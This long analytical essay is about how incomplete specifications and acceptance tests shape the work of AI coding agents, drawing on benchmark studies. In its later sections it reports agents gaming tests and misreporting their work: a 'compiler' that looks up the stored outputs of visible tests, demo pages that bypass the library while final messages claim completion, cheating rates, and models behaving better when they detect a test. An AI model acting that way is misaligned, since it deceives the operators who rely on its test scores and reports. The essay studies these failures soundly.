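In the formula W, S ⊢ R, the fault lies in the domain knowledge W. The user would agree at once with the requirement R that every order leads to exactly one charge. The specification S, "retry after a timeout", would satisfy R if all timed-out payments had failed. The user believes this, but it is false.

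Most of the checks described so far would let this request through. It contains none of the usual vague words, and ten readers would probably agree on what it means. If a filter sampled five programs, all five would retry. A test would expose the problem only if its simulated payment provider sometimes charged the card before timing out. A model might still flag the possibility of a lost response, since this is a familiar problem in online payments. But the user can't say whether the timed-out payments went through, so someone has to check the logs.

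### Agents with part of the requirements

Liu and colleagues built the TiGanEval benchmark around such cases. It has 40 software engineering tasks and 24 research tasks, such as machine learning experiments. Each task has five requirements that a program can check. The agent can discover all five from the code, the records of past runs or its own experiments, but the simulated user knows only some of them and may be wrong about the cause of a problem. The user's first message covers none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The agent can ask questions, but the user answers only from what it knows and otherwise tells the agent to investigate the project.

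In one task, a user called Marek requests a nightly check for services that no longer match their declared settings. Marek explains that a change in the order of the settings shouldn't count as a mismatch, but doesn't mention that a problem lasting several nights should keep a single record, or that deleting a declaration should also delete its records. The agent can work out both unstated rules from the project's documentation and recorded runs.

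The experiment has three conditions:

- Literal: the agent gets the user's partial message and an instruction to do exactly what it requests and infer nothing more.
- Partial: the agent gets the same message and an instruction to treat it as evidence and inspect the project.
- Full: the agent gets the same instruction as in the partial condition, but the user's message states all five requirements.

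After a failed submission, the user describes one visible consequence and asks for a correction. Agents have up to four submissions in the literal and partial conditions and one in the full condition. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the eight frontier models met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, by the fourth | Full, only submission |
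|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

Success on the first submission was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial message than with the full one. The same models usually succeeded when told the requirements explicitly, so a lack of programming skill can't explain most of this drop.

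The size of the loss partly reflects how Liu and colleagues built the tasks. They gave the user a plausible but incomplete or mistaken idea of the solution, and an AI agent tested each task to confirm that the full and partial messages led to different results. The figures therefore don't predict the loss from an ordinary request. The literal condition is also artificial, because it forbids the agent from using what it finds in the project.

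### Why reports from the user helped only partly

Reports from the user more than doubled every model's success rate, but no model did as well as it did with the full message. One reason is the limit on submissions. Each failed submission produces one report, so an agent gets at most three reports before its last attempt. In 89% of the tasks, the user's first message covers at most one requirement. In those tasks, the agent can succeed only by meeting at least one requirement that nobody has mentioned.

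Agents also had trouble fixing the problems the user did report. The frontier models fixed 45% of them in the next submission and another 15% in the one after. They did not fix the remaining 40% in either submission, although they met 84% of those requirements when the full message stated them.

A bug report describes a symptom, and the agent has to work out which rule the program broke. In one task, the user reports that a program did not release the connection after it finished with a network response. The full rule is that the program must close the response exactly once, whether reading finishes, fails or stops halfway, and must never read from it afterwards. An agent that fixes only the reported case may also test only that case, and the test will pass even if the program still breaks the rule in other cases.

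Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs from the partial condition, covering all 12 models they tested, and assigned each one a main cause.

| Main cause | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent replaced a rule documented in the project with its own | 25 |
| The agent's own replay of a past run printed the violation, but the agent didn't fix it | 21 |
| The agent fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
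| The agent followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| The agent never ran the decisive experiment | 5 |
| A repair broke a requirement that the program had met before | 4 |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same call or running out of context | 24 |

Small open models accounted for 14 of the 24 breakdowns. In most of the other runs, the agent mishandled evidence available in the project. Only 10 failures happened because the agent simply trusted the user. In 21, the agent had already produced the evidence itself.

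On Marek's task, GPT-5.6-Luna met one of the five requirements with its first submission and all five with its fourth, including one that no message mentioned. GPT-5.6-Sol met two with its first submission and never improved. It received two reports about the same requirement, fixed only the first symptom, and later resubmitted unchanged work twice.

### How much could the project have supplied?

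Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions and found that 56% of first instructions were incomplete. The agent could have inferred 52% of the useful additions that users made later. But the annotators counted an addition as inferable if any evidence for it existed before the user stated it, including errors and results from the agent's own work. The sessions averaged 17 user messages, so much of this evidence may have appeared only after work began. A filter that read the project at the start could therefore have found at most 52% of the additions in this sample, and probably fewer.

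The sessions come from the dataset in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), collected from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These developers are early adopters, and a company's staff might write different requests.

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the original wording of 163 bug reports and feature requests from 31 projects. On average, each report or request left implicit 4.5 points that mattered for the implementation. For example, one bug report says that the program OpenRefine wrongly removes spaces when it imports tab-separated files. It doesn't say that importing comma-separated files, which uses some of the same code, must keep working as it does now.

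The agents could read the whole project but solved an average of only 31.5% of the tasks across three harnesses and six models. A language model then compared each failed run with reference requirements and a reference plan to find where it first went wrong. Depending on the model and harness, 24.5 to 46.0% of all runs failed because the agent missed or misunderstood a requirement, 5.5 to 17.8% because of a faulty plan, and 7.4 to 37.4% because of faulty code.

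These figures may exaggerate the role of requirements. The model attributed each failure to the earliest mistake, so a run with a missed requirement and a later coding error counted only as a requirements failure. Zhou and colleagues also derived the reference requirements partly from the developers' finished patch and discussion. Some of these requirements may be choices the developers made while working on the patch, which no agent could have found in the project beforehand.

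### Would a filter that reads the project close the gap?

The closest test so far is a plan mode that Liu and colleagues tried with three models. The agent first investigated the project without editing it, and could replay past runs, do experiments and ask the user questions. It then wrote a plan and carried it out.

| Model | Tasks solved without a plan (%) | With a plan (%) | Requirements met without a plan (%) | With a plan (%) |
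|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3.1 | 3.1 | 41.6 | 45.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 21.9 | 17.2 | 68.8 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25.0 | 21.9 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

The agents often stopped exploring too early and carried out a plan that covered only part of the task. They solved two or three fewer tasks, which could be chance. DeepSeek's 11-point drop in requirements met is less likely to be chance, because its results varied by only about 1 point between repeated runs.

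This was one simple design, and a filter that checks specific assumptions might do better. For the payment request, it could list what must be true for a retry to be safe, look up each point in the logs, then ask the user, "Most payments that timed out had gone through. Should the module check a payment's status before retrying?" The user couldn't have supplied this fact but can easily answer the question. For the deletion service, the filter could count the accounts that have no recent login but still send requests through another program.

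Such a filter needs access to records, not just code, and it has to pick the right assumptions to check. It also can't find what the records don't contain. If the accountant never wrote down that collecting a debt requires the customer's address, reading the project won't reveal it. Other facts can be discovered only by running the new program.

### Why no specification is complete in advance

*On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (William Swartout and Robert Balzer, 1982) argues that developers can't finish the specification before they start the program. One reason is that the available technology may force a change to the specification. For example, storing a stack (a list where the last item in is the first out) in a fixed-size array gives it a maximum depth that the specification never mentioned. The other reason is that an implementation can suggest improvements.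 A developer who reuses an existing pattern-matching routine for an editor's search command may decide to offer wild cards in searches.

Both could happen with the deletion service. The billing system might answer only 1,000 queries a night, and the operator would then have to decide what happens to accounts the job couldn't check. Or the agent might find an existing page for restoring blocked accounts, and the operator might then decide to block accounts instead of erasing them. Neither decision would have come up while the operator was writing the request.

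*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion from economics and law. A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. People can rarely write one, and the paper argues that the rewards designers set for AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons. The table applies four of these reasons to the deletion service.

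| Reason for the gap | Example | What a check before the work can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | Customers who connect through another program | Find it, if the check uses a source that covers it |
| Covering everything costs too much | The exact wording of each log message | Help the operator decide which gaps to leave |
| Nobody can observe the condition | Whether a customer will ever come back | Prompt the operator to choose a substitute, such as 90 days without a login |
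| The parties expect to know more later | How many customers will ask for their accounts back | Remind the operator to plan a review |

People manage with incomplete contracts partly because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a worker's contract pays for each box carried across a room and doesn't mention a vase in the way. The worker will walk around the vase, because the contract has an implied term against breaking things. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore expect AI systems to also need norms from outside their stated goal.

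Current language models have probably learned many such norms, including that customers shouldn't pay twice. But the worker can see the vase, while the coding agent has to search the logs to discover that a retry would charge a customer twice. Norms also don't settle every case. Breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment.

### When it is better to build first

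If no specification can be complete, an operator might do better to have a first version built and see what is wrong with it. Brooks, writing about human development in *No Silver Bullet* (1986), argued that clients can't specify a modern software product completely and correctly before they have tried some versions of it. Kent Beck, who created Extreme Programming, objects to writing the whole specification first in AI coding because this assumes that developers will learn nothing during implementation that would change it (quoted in Fowler's *Fragments*, 2026). Tornhill's *A Blast from the Past* also describes implementation as part of discovering what to build.

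Coding agents strengthen this argument because they make a first version cheap enough for an operator to throw away. Baumann and colleagues found a median cost of $2.71 per 100 committed lines in the sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code.

TiGanEval provides some support too. The next table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the three models that did best after four submissions.

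| Model | Software, first | Software, by the fourth | Software, full message | Research, first | Research, by the fourth | Research, full message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 30.0 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 8.3 | 20.8 | 50.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 40.0 | 82.5 | 95.0 | 8.3 | 29.2 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.5 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 4.2 | 20.8 | 54.2 |

On the software tasks, up to three user reports of what went wrong made up for most of what the first message had left out. The user could notice these problems without knowing the requirements in advance.

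But someone has to notice them. O'Reilly's *the right amount of spec for agentic development* points out that a short prompt seems to save effort until the corrections start, and a person then has to judge every result. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns.

Berry and Wing (1984) suggest that writing a specification and building a prototype may both work because the final implementation is then the second time somebody thinks carefully about the problem. If so, an operator who lets an agent build the prototype and only glances at the result loses much of the benefit.

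### When a first version teaches too little or too late

Building first is a poor way to discover requirements for actions that nobody can undo. If the first run of the deletion job erases the accounts of customers on leave, the operator learns of the mistake from their complaints, after the data is gone. A safer first version would only list the accounts it would delete, so that the accountant and customer support could object. Running this version can still reveal mistakes, but only those that people can recognize from a list.

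Rare faults may not show up in a trial. If a share p of orders would trigger the fault, the chance of seeing it at least once in n orders is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the retry module charges one order in 200 twice. A trial with 100 orders has a 39% chance of revealing the fault. With 1,000 orders, the chance is over 99%, but about five real customers will pay twice. A simulated payment provider would avoid that harm, but it reveals the fault only if the simulator's developer already knows that responses can go missing.

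Prototypes also tend to leave out the cases where requirements are most often missing. Brooks notes that they typically perform the main tasks but don't try to handle exceptions or invalid input. An operator who tries a prototype of the deletion service on three ordinary accounts won't learn how it handles a blank login date.

Users never see some faults. In TiGanEval's research tasks, a program can miss a requirement about an experiment's range or controls and still run without an error. The models recovered much less of the loss on these tasks, even though the simulated user always received a report of a problem. A real user might see a plausible result and accept it.

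Security flaws can stay hidden in the same way. A user who tries a login page can find that it works and not notice that an attacker could get in. Baumann and colleagues ran a code scanner on the changes developers had committed. Changes written almost entirely by the agent introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code written by people. The projects may have differed in other ways, so the agent may not be the whole cause.

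## What happens when the acceptance tests become the agent's target?

Suppose an operator has fixed every gap that a check can find, so the task specification is complete, has only one reasonable reading, and has tests covering its acceptance criteria. An agent that can run those tests while it works gets a score only from the tests, even though the rest of the specification also describes the job. Two experiments from 2026 measured how far that score can differ from how well the agent's work meets the rest of the specification.

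### A running program as the specification

The specification had almost no gaps in the Microsoft experiment in which agents rebuilt a data table. Ma and colleagues gave each agent a working table written in the web framework React and asked for a library that behaves identically in Angular, another framework. An agent can read the original's source code to find out, for example, what a third click on a column heading should do. Where the written task is unclear, the original's behavior counts as correct, including its bugs.

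Both agents ran in GitHub's Copilot CLI, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. Each attempted the task three times in each of three conditions, which makes 18 runs:

- No tests: the agent had to compare its work with the original by its own means and stop when it believed the library was complete.
- Tests with a caution: the agent could run 222 browser tests, and its instructions told it to treat them as an aid and not as the goal.
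- Tests without the caution: the instructions told the agent to stop once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

Agents with access to the tests saw only each test's name and whether it passed. When agents had no access, Ma and colleagues ran the same 222 tests afterwards.

| Condition | Model | Tests passed in the three runs | Runs with unused or missing library parts |
|---|---|---|---|
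| No tests | Claude | 165, 177, 189 | 0 |
| No tests | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0 |
| Tests with a caution | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0 |
| Tests with a caution | GPT | 161, 221, 222 | 2 |
| Tests without the caution | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 2 |
| Tests without the caution | GPT | 221, 221, 222 | 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviors. They had written unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation, but five of the six never considered testing user interactions in a browser, and the sixth decided its unit tests were enough.

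Access to the tests closed almost all of these gaps. The one low score came from a GPT run that never used the tests. But Claude took 65 to 221 minutes with the tests, compared with 17 to 27 minutes without them, and it ran the suite 35 to 114 times.

### Does the library do anything?

A browser test needs a page, so an agent had to build a demonstration page before it could run the tests. A sorting test passes if the table on that page sorts correctly, even if the sorting code is in the page itself, where it is no use to the next developer, instead of in the library.

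Ma and colleagues therefore audited row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation in each delivery. For each part, they looked for the code in the library and then checked whether the page called it. This gave 48 verdicts across the 12 runs with access to the tests. In 28 cases, they found no sign that the page bypassed the library. In 12, the library contained the code but the page used its own copy, and in 8, the library had no such code. The last two groups, 20 cases in all, came from seven runs.

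An auditor can be misled by reading code, so the researchers confirmed the verdicts with an experiment. They replaced a library function with one that does nothing and reran the relevant tests. In one Claude run with a perfect score, disabling the resizing function made 12 of the 29 resizing tests fail. In a GPT run with the same score, all 29 still passed because nothing on the page used the function. Disabling the other 11 bypassed parts didn't change the results either.

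The agents gave no warning in their final messages. In one GPT run, the agent listed sorting, selection and resizing among its achievements but delivered only a single 1,758-line file, with no library. In another, the agent had planned while working to build only what the tests could check.

Claude made smaller omissions even when the library was intact. None of the six libraries it built with access to the acceptance tests included unit tests or the file needed to publish the library, while all three it built without access included that file and 10 or 11 files of unit tests.

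### Could ambiguity be the cause?

The original program fully determines how the new code should behave, but not whether it must be reusable. The reusability requirement came from a sentence in the written task, which specified "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out monolithic demos. In principle, an agent could have misread that sentence.

This is unlikely, because the sentence was the same in all 18 runs and all six agents without the tests delivered a library. Several agents that left parts of their library unused or missing still described it as finished in their final message. The tests weren't misleading either, since a correct library would pass all 222.

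However, the agents without the tests built no page that the tests could use, so Ma and colleagues wrote those pages and connected them to the libraries. This weakens the comparison because these agents could have left parts out, but had little opportunity to build a part and then bypass it.

The sample is also small, with one component and two models. If access to the tests made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven runs in 12 against none in six would occur about 4% of the time. That calculation treats the two models as alike, although GPT accounts for five of the seven cases. The caution may have helped Claude, but three runs per condition are too few to tell, and the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways. Ma and colleagues present the result as proof that the problem can occur and make no claim about how often it does.

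### Features alone and in combination

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, compares tests the agent can see with tests it never sees. Its 30 programming tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each task comes with a written specification and visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query.

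The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The hidden tests check only what the specification already requires, and the reference solution passes both the visible and hidden tests. So if a program scores higher on the visible tests than on the hidden ones, the visible score overstates how much of the specification the program meets.

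Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. It rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, or about 50 points from the JSON parser to the kernel. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), so length is only a rough guide. Weaker models had larger gaps, and the main models tested, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the newest.

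Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which fits a definition based on results but explains little about how the gap arose. Combining features is harder than building them one by one, so an agent that never saw a test would probably also do worse on the hidden set, but the experiment didn't include such an agent for comparison. One database had separate code for each feature, and the parts couldn't share information about columns. It passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones, with no sign of an attempt to cheat.

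Deliberate exploits were rare, but one was extreme. When asked to write a C compiler, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the software managing the run discarded it because the lookup table had a better visible score.

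Showing the agents more tests helped only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues showed them tests that combine features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points for the SQL database, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. Such tests seem to help when an agent can make the features work together but had no reason to, and not when the combinations are too difficult for it.

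### How often do agents cheat?

Developers report some rates of deliberate reward hacking in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Benchmarks such as ImpossibleBench test for cheating with coding problems that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that on Anthropic's problems of this type, Claude Mythos Preview cheated at a rate of 37.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 45.0%. When the models were told not to cheat, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

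How often a model tries to cheat depends heavily on the test. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat about 80% of the time on an early version of its MirrorCode tasks, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). MIRI also cites an analysis by the coding-tool company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. A second model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

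More recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios covering agents' work in general, not just coding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of cases, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

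In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a quick study that peralice calls tentative, the same two Claude models had rates of about 10% and 30% on a different benchmark. In one environment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. If a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, a low published rate may not carry over to an operator's project. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

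Agents' final messages may be getting more truthful. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's June system card, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

Some apparent cheating comes from ambiguous wording that a requirements check could have settled. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which GPT-6 Astra is told that the task measures "your ability" at chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined "your ability" as what the model can work out for itself, it used the program in none of five attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, and the definition came close to banning the program. Still, for this prompt at least, a clearer specification is the first remedy to try.

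### A criterion is a sample

Acceptance tests check a sample of the behaviors a specification requires. If the agent builds the program without looking at the tests, the pass rate is a useful estimate of how many of those behaviors the program gets right. A program that gets three quarters of them right will pass roughly three quarters of a random selection of tests.

This changes when the agent sees which tests fail and keeps working until none do. Let q be the share of required behaviors that the program gets right at the start, t the share that the tests cover, and g the share of untested faults that the agent's repairs happen to fix as well. If the repairs break nothing, the share of correct behaviors once every test passes is:

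q + (1 − q) × (t + (1 − t) × g)

A program might start with 75% of its required behaviors correct and have tests for a tenth of all behaviors. Before the agent sees the test results, the score is a fair estimate of how much of the program is correct. If each repair then addresses the general rule behind a failure, the repairs might also fix 80% of the untested failures (g = 0.8), and the program ends at about 96% correct. If each repair addresses only the tested case, g is 0 and the program ends at 77.5%. The test score is 100% in both cases, so the operator can't use it to tell the two programs apart.

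The lookup table did even worse than a g of 0, because it replaced code that had worked. Milder cases are harder to recognize. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs of overfitting to visible tests, such as code that checks for a test's sample inputs or file paths. In one example, an agent working on Carbon, a date library, noticed that the tests explicitly set the default conversion factors yet expected calendar arithmetic. It wrote a condition for that configuration because of the tests, though the condition might also be right in general.

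The formula also assumes that the tests sample every kind of requirement, but they often don't. None of the 222 table tests could detect where the code was, so the same deliveries would have passed a thousand more tests of that type.

A respected test suite can also omit a whole category of tests. Claude Opus 4.6, under human supervision, wrote a 186,000-line C compiler that passes all of the 900-plus programs in a suite developers use to check production compilers. Zhao and colleagues ran the compiler on their own tests, where it passed 97.8% of the visible set and 83.3% of the hidden one. Nearly all the difference came from 61 invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. Judging by the published percentages, the compiler accepted most of them. The suite used in development contains only valid programs, so it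 never tested whether the compiler rejects invalid ones.

### What holds a contractor to the rest?

If a customer accepted a data table on the basis of the same 222 browser tests, a human web developer could also put the code in the demonstration page and send an invoice. But the contract covers the reusable library too, and the customer may demand a repair or withhold payment when the next team finds nothing to reuse. The developer also needs references and further orders. These pressures give the developer a reason to meet any requirement the customer might eventually find unmet, even if no test covers it.

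They can even extend to things nobody wrote down, as when the contractor in the canceled data-processing project accepted complaints that no requirement covered.

A coding agent's involvement normally ends with its final message, so it is unaffected by whether the operator uses it again or a colleague discovers the empty library a month later. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but that reputation depends on millions of tasks and partly on benchmark scores, which rise when agents pass tests. Any commitment to the untested part of a specification has to come from the model's training or its instructions. That commitment exists to some degree, since four runs passed all 222 tests with a working library, but an operator can't count on it, because the same model with the same instructions sometimes delivered a working library and sometimes didn't.

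Reputation and contracts work best against shortcuts that somebody takes knowingly. They would have helped less with the C compiler, because its human supervisor relied on the same incomplete test suite as the model. A contractor who delivered that compiler would at least have to answer the first customer who complained, whereas an agent's operator has to notice the fault, work out which requirement it violates and start a new run.

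## What changes when the agent writes its own tests?

Many operators supply no acceptance tests, so the agent writes its own, runs them, and reports the work as finished when they pass. The agent has no outside test suite to overfit, but it can build the same misunderstanding of the request into both the program and the tests.

### Where the expected result comes from

A test runs a program on an input and uses a test oracle to decide whether the output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, illustrates why deciding this can be difficult with a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Anyone can run it on the year 1900 and see that it returns "false", but to call this answer correct, the test writer has to know that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. Researchers call the difficulty of obtaining such knowledge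 the oracle problem.

Anyone can look up the rule for leap years, but the rule for the deletion service depends on what the operator wants. Suppose the agent takes "inactive" to refer to the status field and not to logins. It writes this program:

```
for account in accounts:
    if account.status == "inactive":
        erase(account)
```

It also writes this test:

```
Given an account with the status "inactive"
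When the nightly job runs
Then the account no longer exists
```

The test passes because the agent based both the program and the test on the same interpretation of the task. An operator who wanted to remove people who had stopped logging in would reject the program, but no result of this test could have shown them that the agent had interpreted the task differently.

Self-authored tests can still catch slips where the program differs from what the agent meant to write. If the agent had typed `!=` instead of `==`, the program would have kept the account and the test would have failed. But the tests can't catch a misreading if the agent also relied on it to choose the expected result. Writing the test before the program doesn't help if the agent has already settled on the wrong reading.

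### What a passed test is worth

Suppose 20% of an agent's programs are wrong. Before any testing, an operator can be 80% confident in a given program. Let w be the share of programs that are wrong and d the share of wrong programs that the tests catch. After a pass, the confidence is:

(1 − w) / ((1 − w) + w × (1 − d))

The next table applies this formula to 1,000 invented programs.

| | Tests that catch 80% of wrong programs | Self-authored tests that catch 10% |
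|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that pass | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 40 | 180 |
| Wrong programs that fail | 160 | 20 |
| Share of passing programs that are correct | 95% | 82% |

The agent would report "all tests pass" in both cases. About one in 20 passing programs is wrong with the better tests, compared with nearly one in five with tests the agent wrote itself, which is barely lower than the share before testing.

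A figure as low as 10% doesn't require careless tests. Let s be the share of wrong programs whose tests contain the same mistake, and c the share of the other wrong programs that the tests catch. Then:

d = (1 − s) × c

If the tests catch 80% of ordinary slips but seven in eight wrong programs come from a shared misreading, d is 0.125 × 0.8, or 10%. More tests based on the same reading can only raise c. Even if they caught every slip, d would rise to 12.5%, and confidence after a pass would still be 82%. If shared misreadings accounted for only half of the wrong programs, the original tests would catch 40% of wrong programs, and confidence after a pass would be 87%.

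The calculation assumes that correct programs always pass. If only a share a of them do, the confidence becomes:

a × (1 − w) / (a × (1 − w) + w × (1 − d))

When correct and wrong programs pass equally often, a pass carries no information and the confidence stays at 80%.

### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured what happens when nobody checks an agent's work between requests. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent receives each request in a fresh conversation, along with the project as it stood after the previous request. Hidden tests grade every submission, but the agent never learns the result. Ten models attempted each chain eight times.

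On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. A chain counts as complete if the project passes all the hidden tests at the end. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 came last with 39%.

The drop from 95% to 51% doesn't prove that one mistake leads to another. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each request, regardless of what came before, would get through 20 requests without a mistake 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The agents managed this in 39% of attempts. The 51% is higher because it includes chains in which the agent later repaired what it had broken.

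Better evidence comes from giving a model the same new request on two versions of a project, one with the model's own unnoticed mistake and one with the original developers' code up to that point. The table shows how often the model failed the request on each version.

| Model | Failures on the developers' code (%) | Failures after its own mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1 | 21.8 |
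| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6 | 25.0 |

The difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two are too large for that. When the agents' own code had passed the hidden tests, every model did nearly as well on it as on human code. The gap was at most 4 percentage points, so the problem was not simply that the agents had written the code themselves.

The agents ran tests on 97% of requests, and 59% of the mistakes followed a passing run. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, so a passing final run was almost no help in predicting whether the work was correct. The tests may have been more useful earlier, when agents could still fix the errors they found. The count of test runs also includes runs of the project's existing tests, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tests the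 agents wrote themselves.

In 44% of cases, the first failure in a chain broke something that had worked before, usually something the agent had built for an earlier request. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had added three decorators (markers that a programmer places above a function) to a library for command-line programs, and each worked alone. The next request was for a way to combine them on one function. In its new conversation, the agent saw that the decorators were recent and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve." Its rewrite stopped two of them from working alone, but it tested only the combination and submitted the work after all 41 application tests passed. Two hidden tests from the earlier request then failed.

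The second request didn't mention using a decorator alone, so the agent's reading was not absurd. Across the ten models, half of the graded attempts at this request failed. An ordinary project would probably still have the acceptance tests from the earlier request, and they would have exposed the problem. In a related experiment, making such tests visible raised success by 4 to 5 points for the two models with comparable data.

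Some of the recorded failures are also doubtful. A model wrote the specifications from the developers' tests. A second model later judged that 795 of the 4,787 failures (17%) came from hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it.

### Tests that fail correct programs

In an appendix to the same paper, Cuadron and Gupta test the assumption that correct programs always pass. They had four models write test suites from the specification alone, then ran each suite on the developers' correct program and, where available, on wrong programs that the same model had written for the request. The last column shows the result of the formula above, again assuming that 20% of programs are wrong.

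| Author of the tests | Suites that accept the correct human program (%) | Suites that catch a wrong program (%) | Projects with a wrong program | Confidence after a pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9 | 13.0 | 7 | 72 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5 | 68.5 | 8 | 82 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1 | 50.8 | 10 | 71 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2 | 83.5 | 20 | 91 |

For two of the models, a pass would lower the confidence from its initial 80%. This is a warning about the assumption, not an estimate for real projects. The rates for wrong programs come from only 7 to 20 projects per model, and the 95% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 1 to 29%. An agent's correct program would also probably pass the agent's own tests more often than someone else's program does, because the agent makes the same choices when writing the program and the tests.

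That may also explain why so many suites failed the human program. A specification leaves details open, and a test has to expect something definite. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark of test suites that agents write from specifications, separates three causes when such a test fails on the reference program:

- The specification has a sentence showing that the test's expectation doesn't follow from it. The test is at fault.
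- The specification has a sentence that conflicts with what the reference program does. The specification is misleading.
- The specification doesn't address the behavior at all. It is underspecified.

Suppose the agent's tests for the deletion service require an account with an unpaid invoice to be deleted, but a correct program keeps it. This is the third case, because the request doesn't mention invoices. The failed test exposes the kind of gap that a completeness check is meant to find, but finding it this way requires a correct program to test, which nobody has at the start of a job.

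When a test fails, the agent also has to decide whether to change the program or the test. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) examines a method in which a model writes tests and a program, then repeatedly repairs both. These repairs can change a correct test to match a faulty program. Revising without tests is not safe either, since a small model that only reread and revised its own code broke three correct functions and fixed none.

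The paper also compares tests written with and without an explicit list of the specification's rules. Without the list, the model wrote no tests for invalid input on any task, whereas with it the model wrote one for every rule that required an error. A list of rules can therefore fill gaps in the tests, but if the agent compiles the list itself and misreads a rule, the test for that rule will check for the wrong behavior.

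### Does writing tests change the result?

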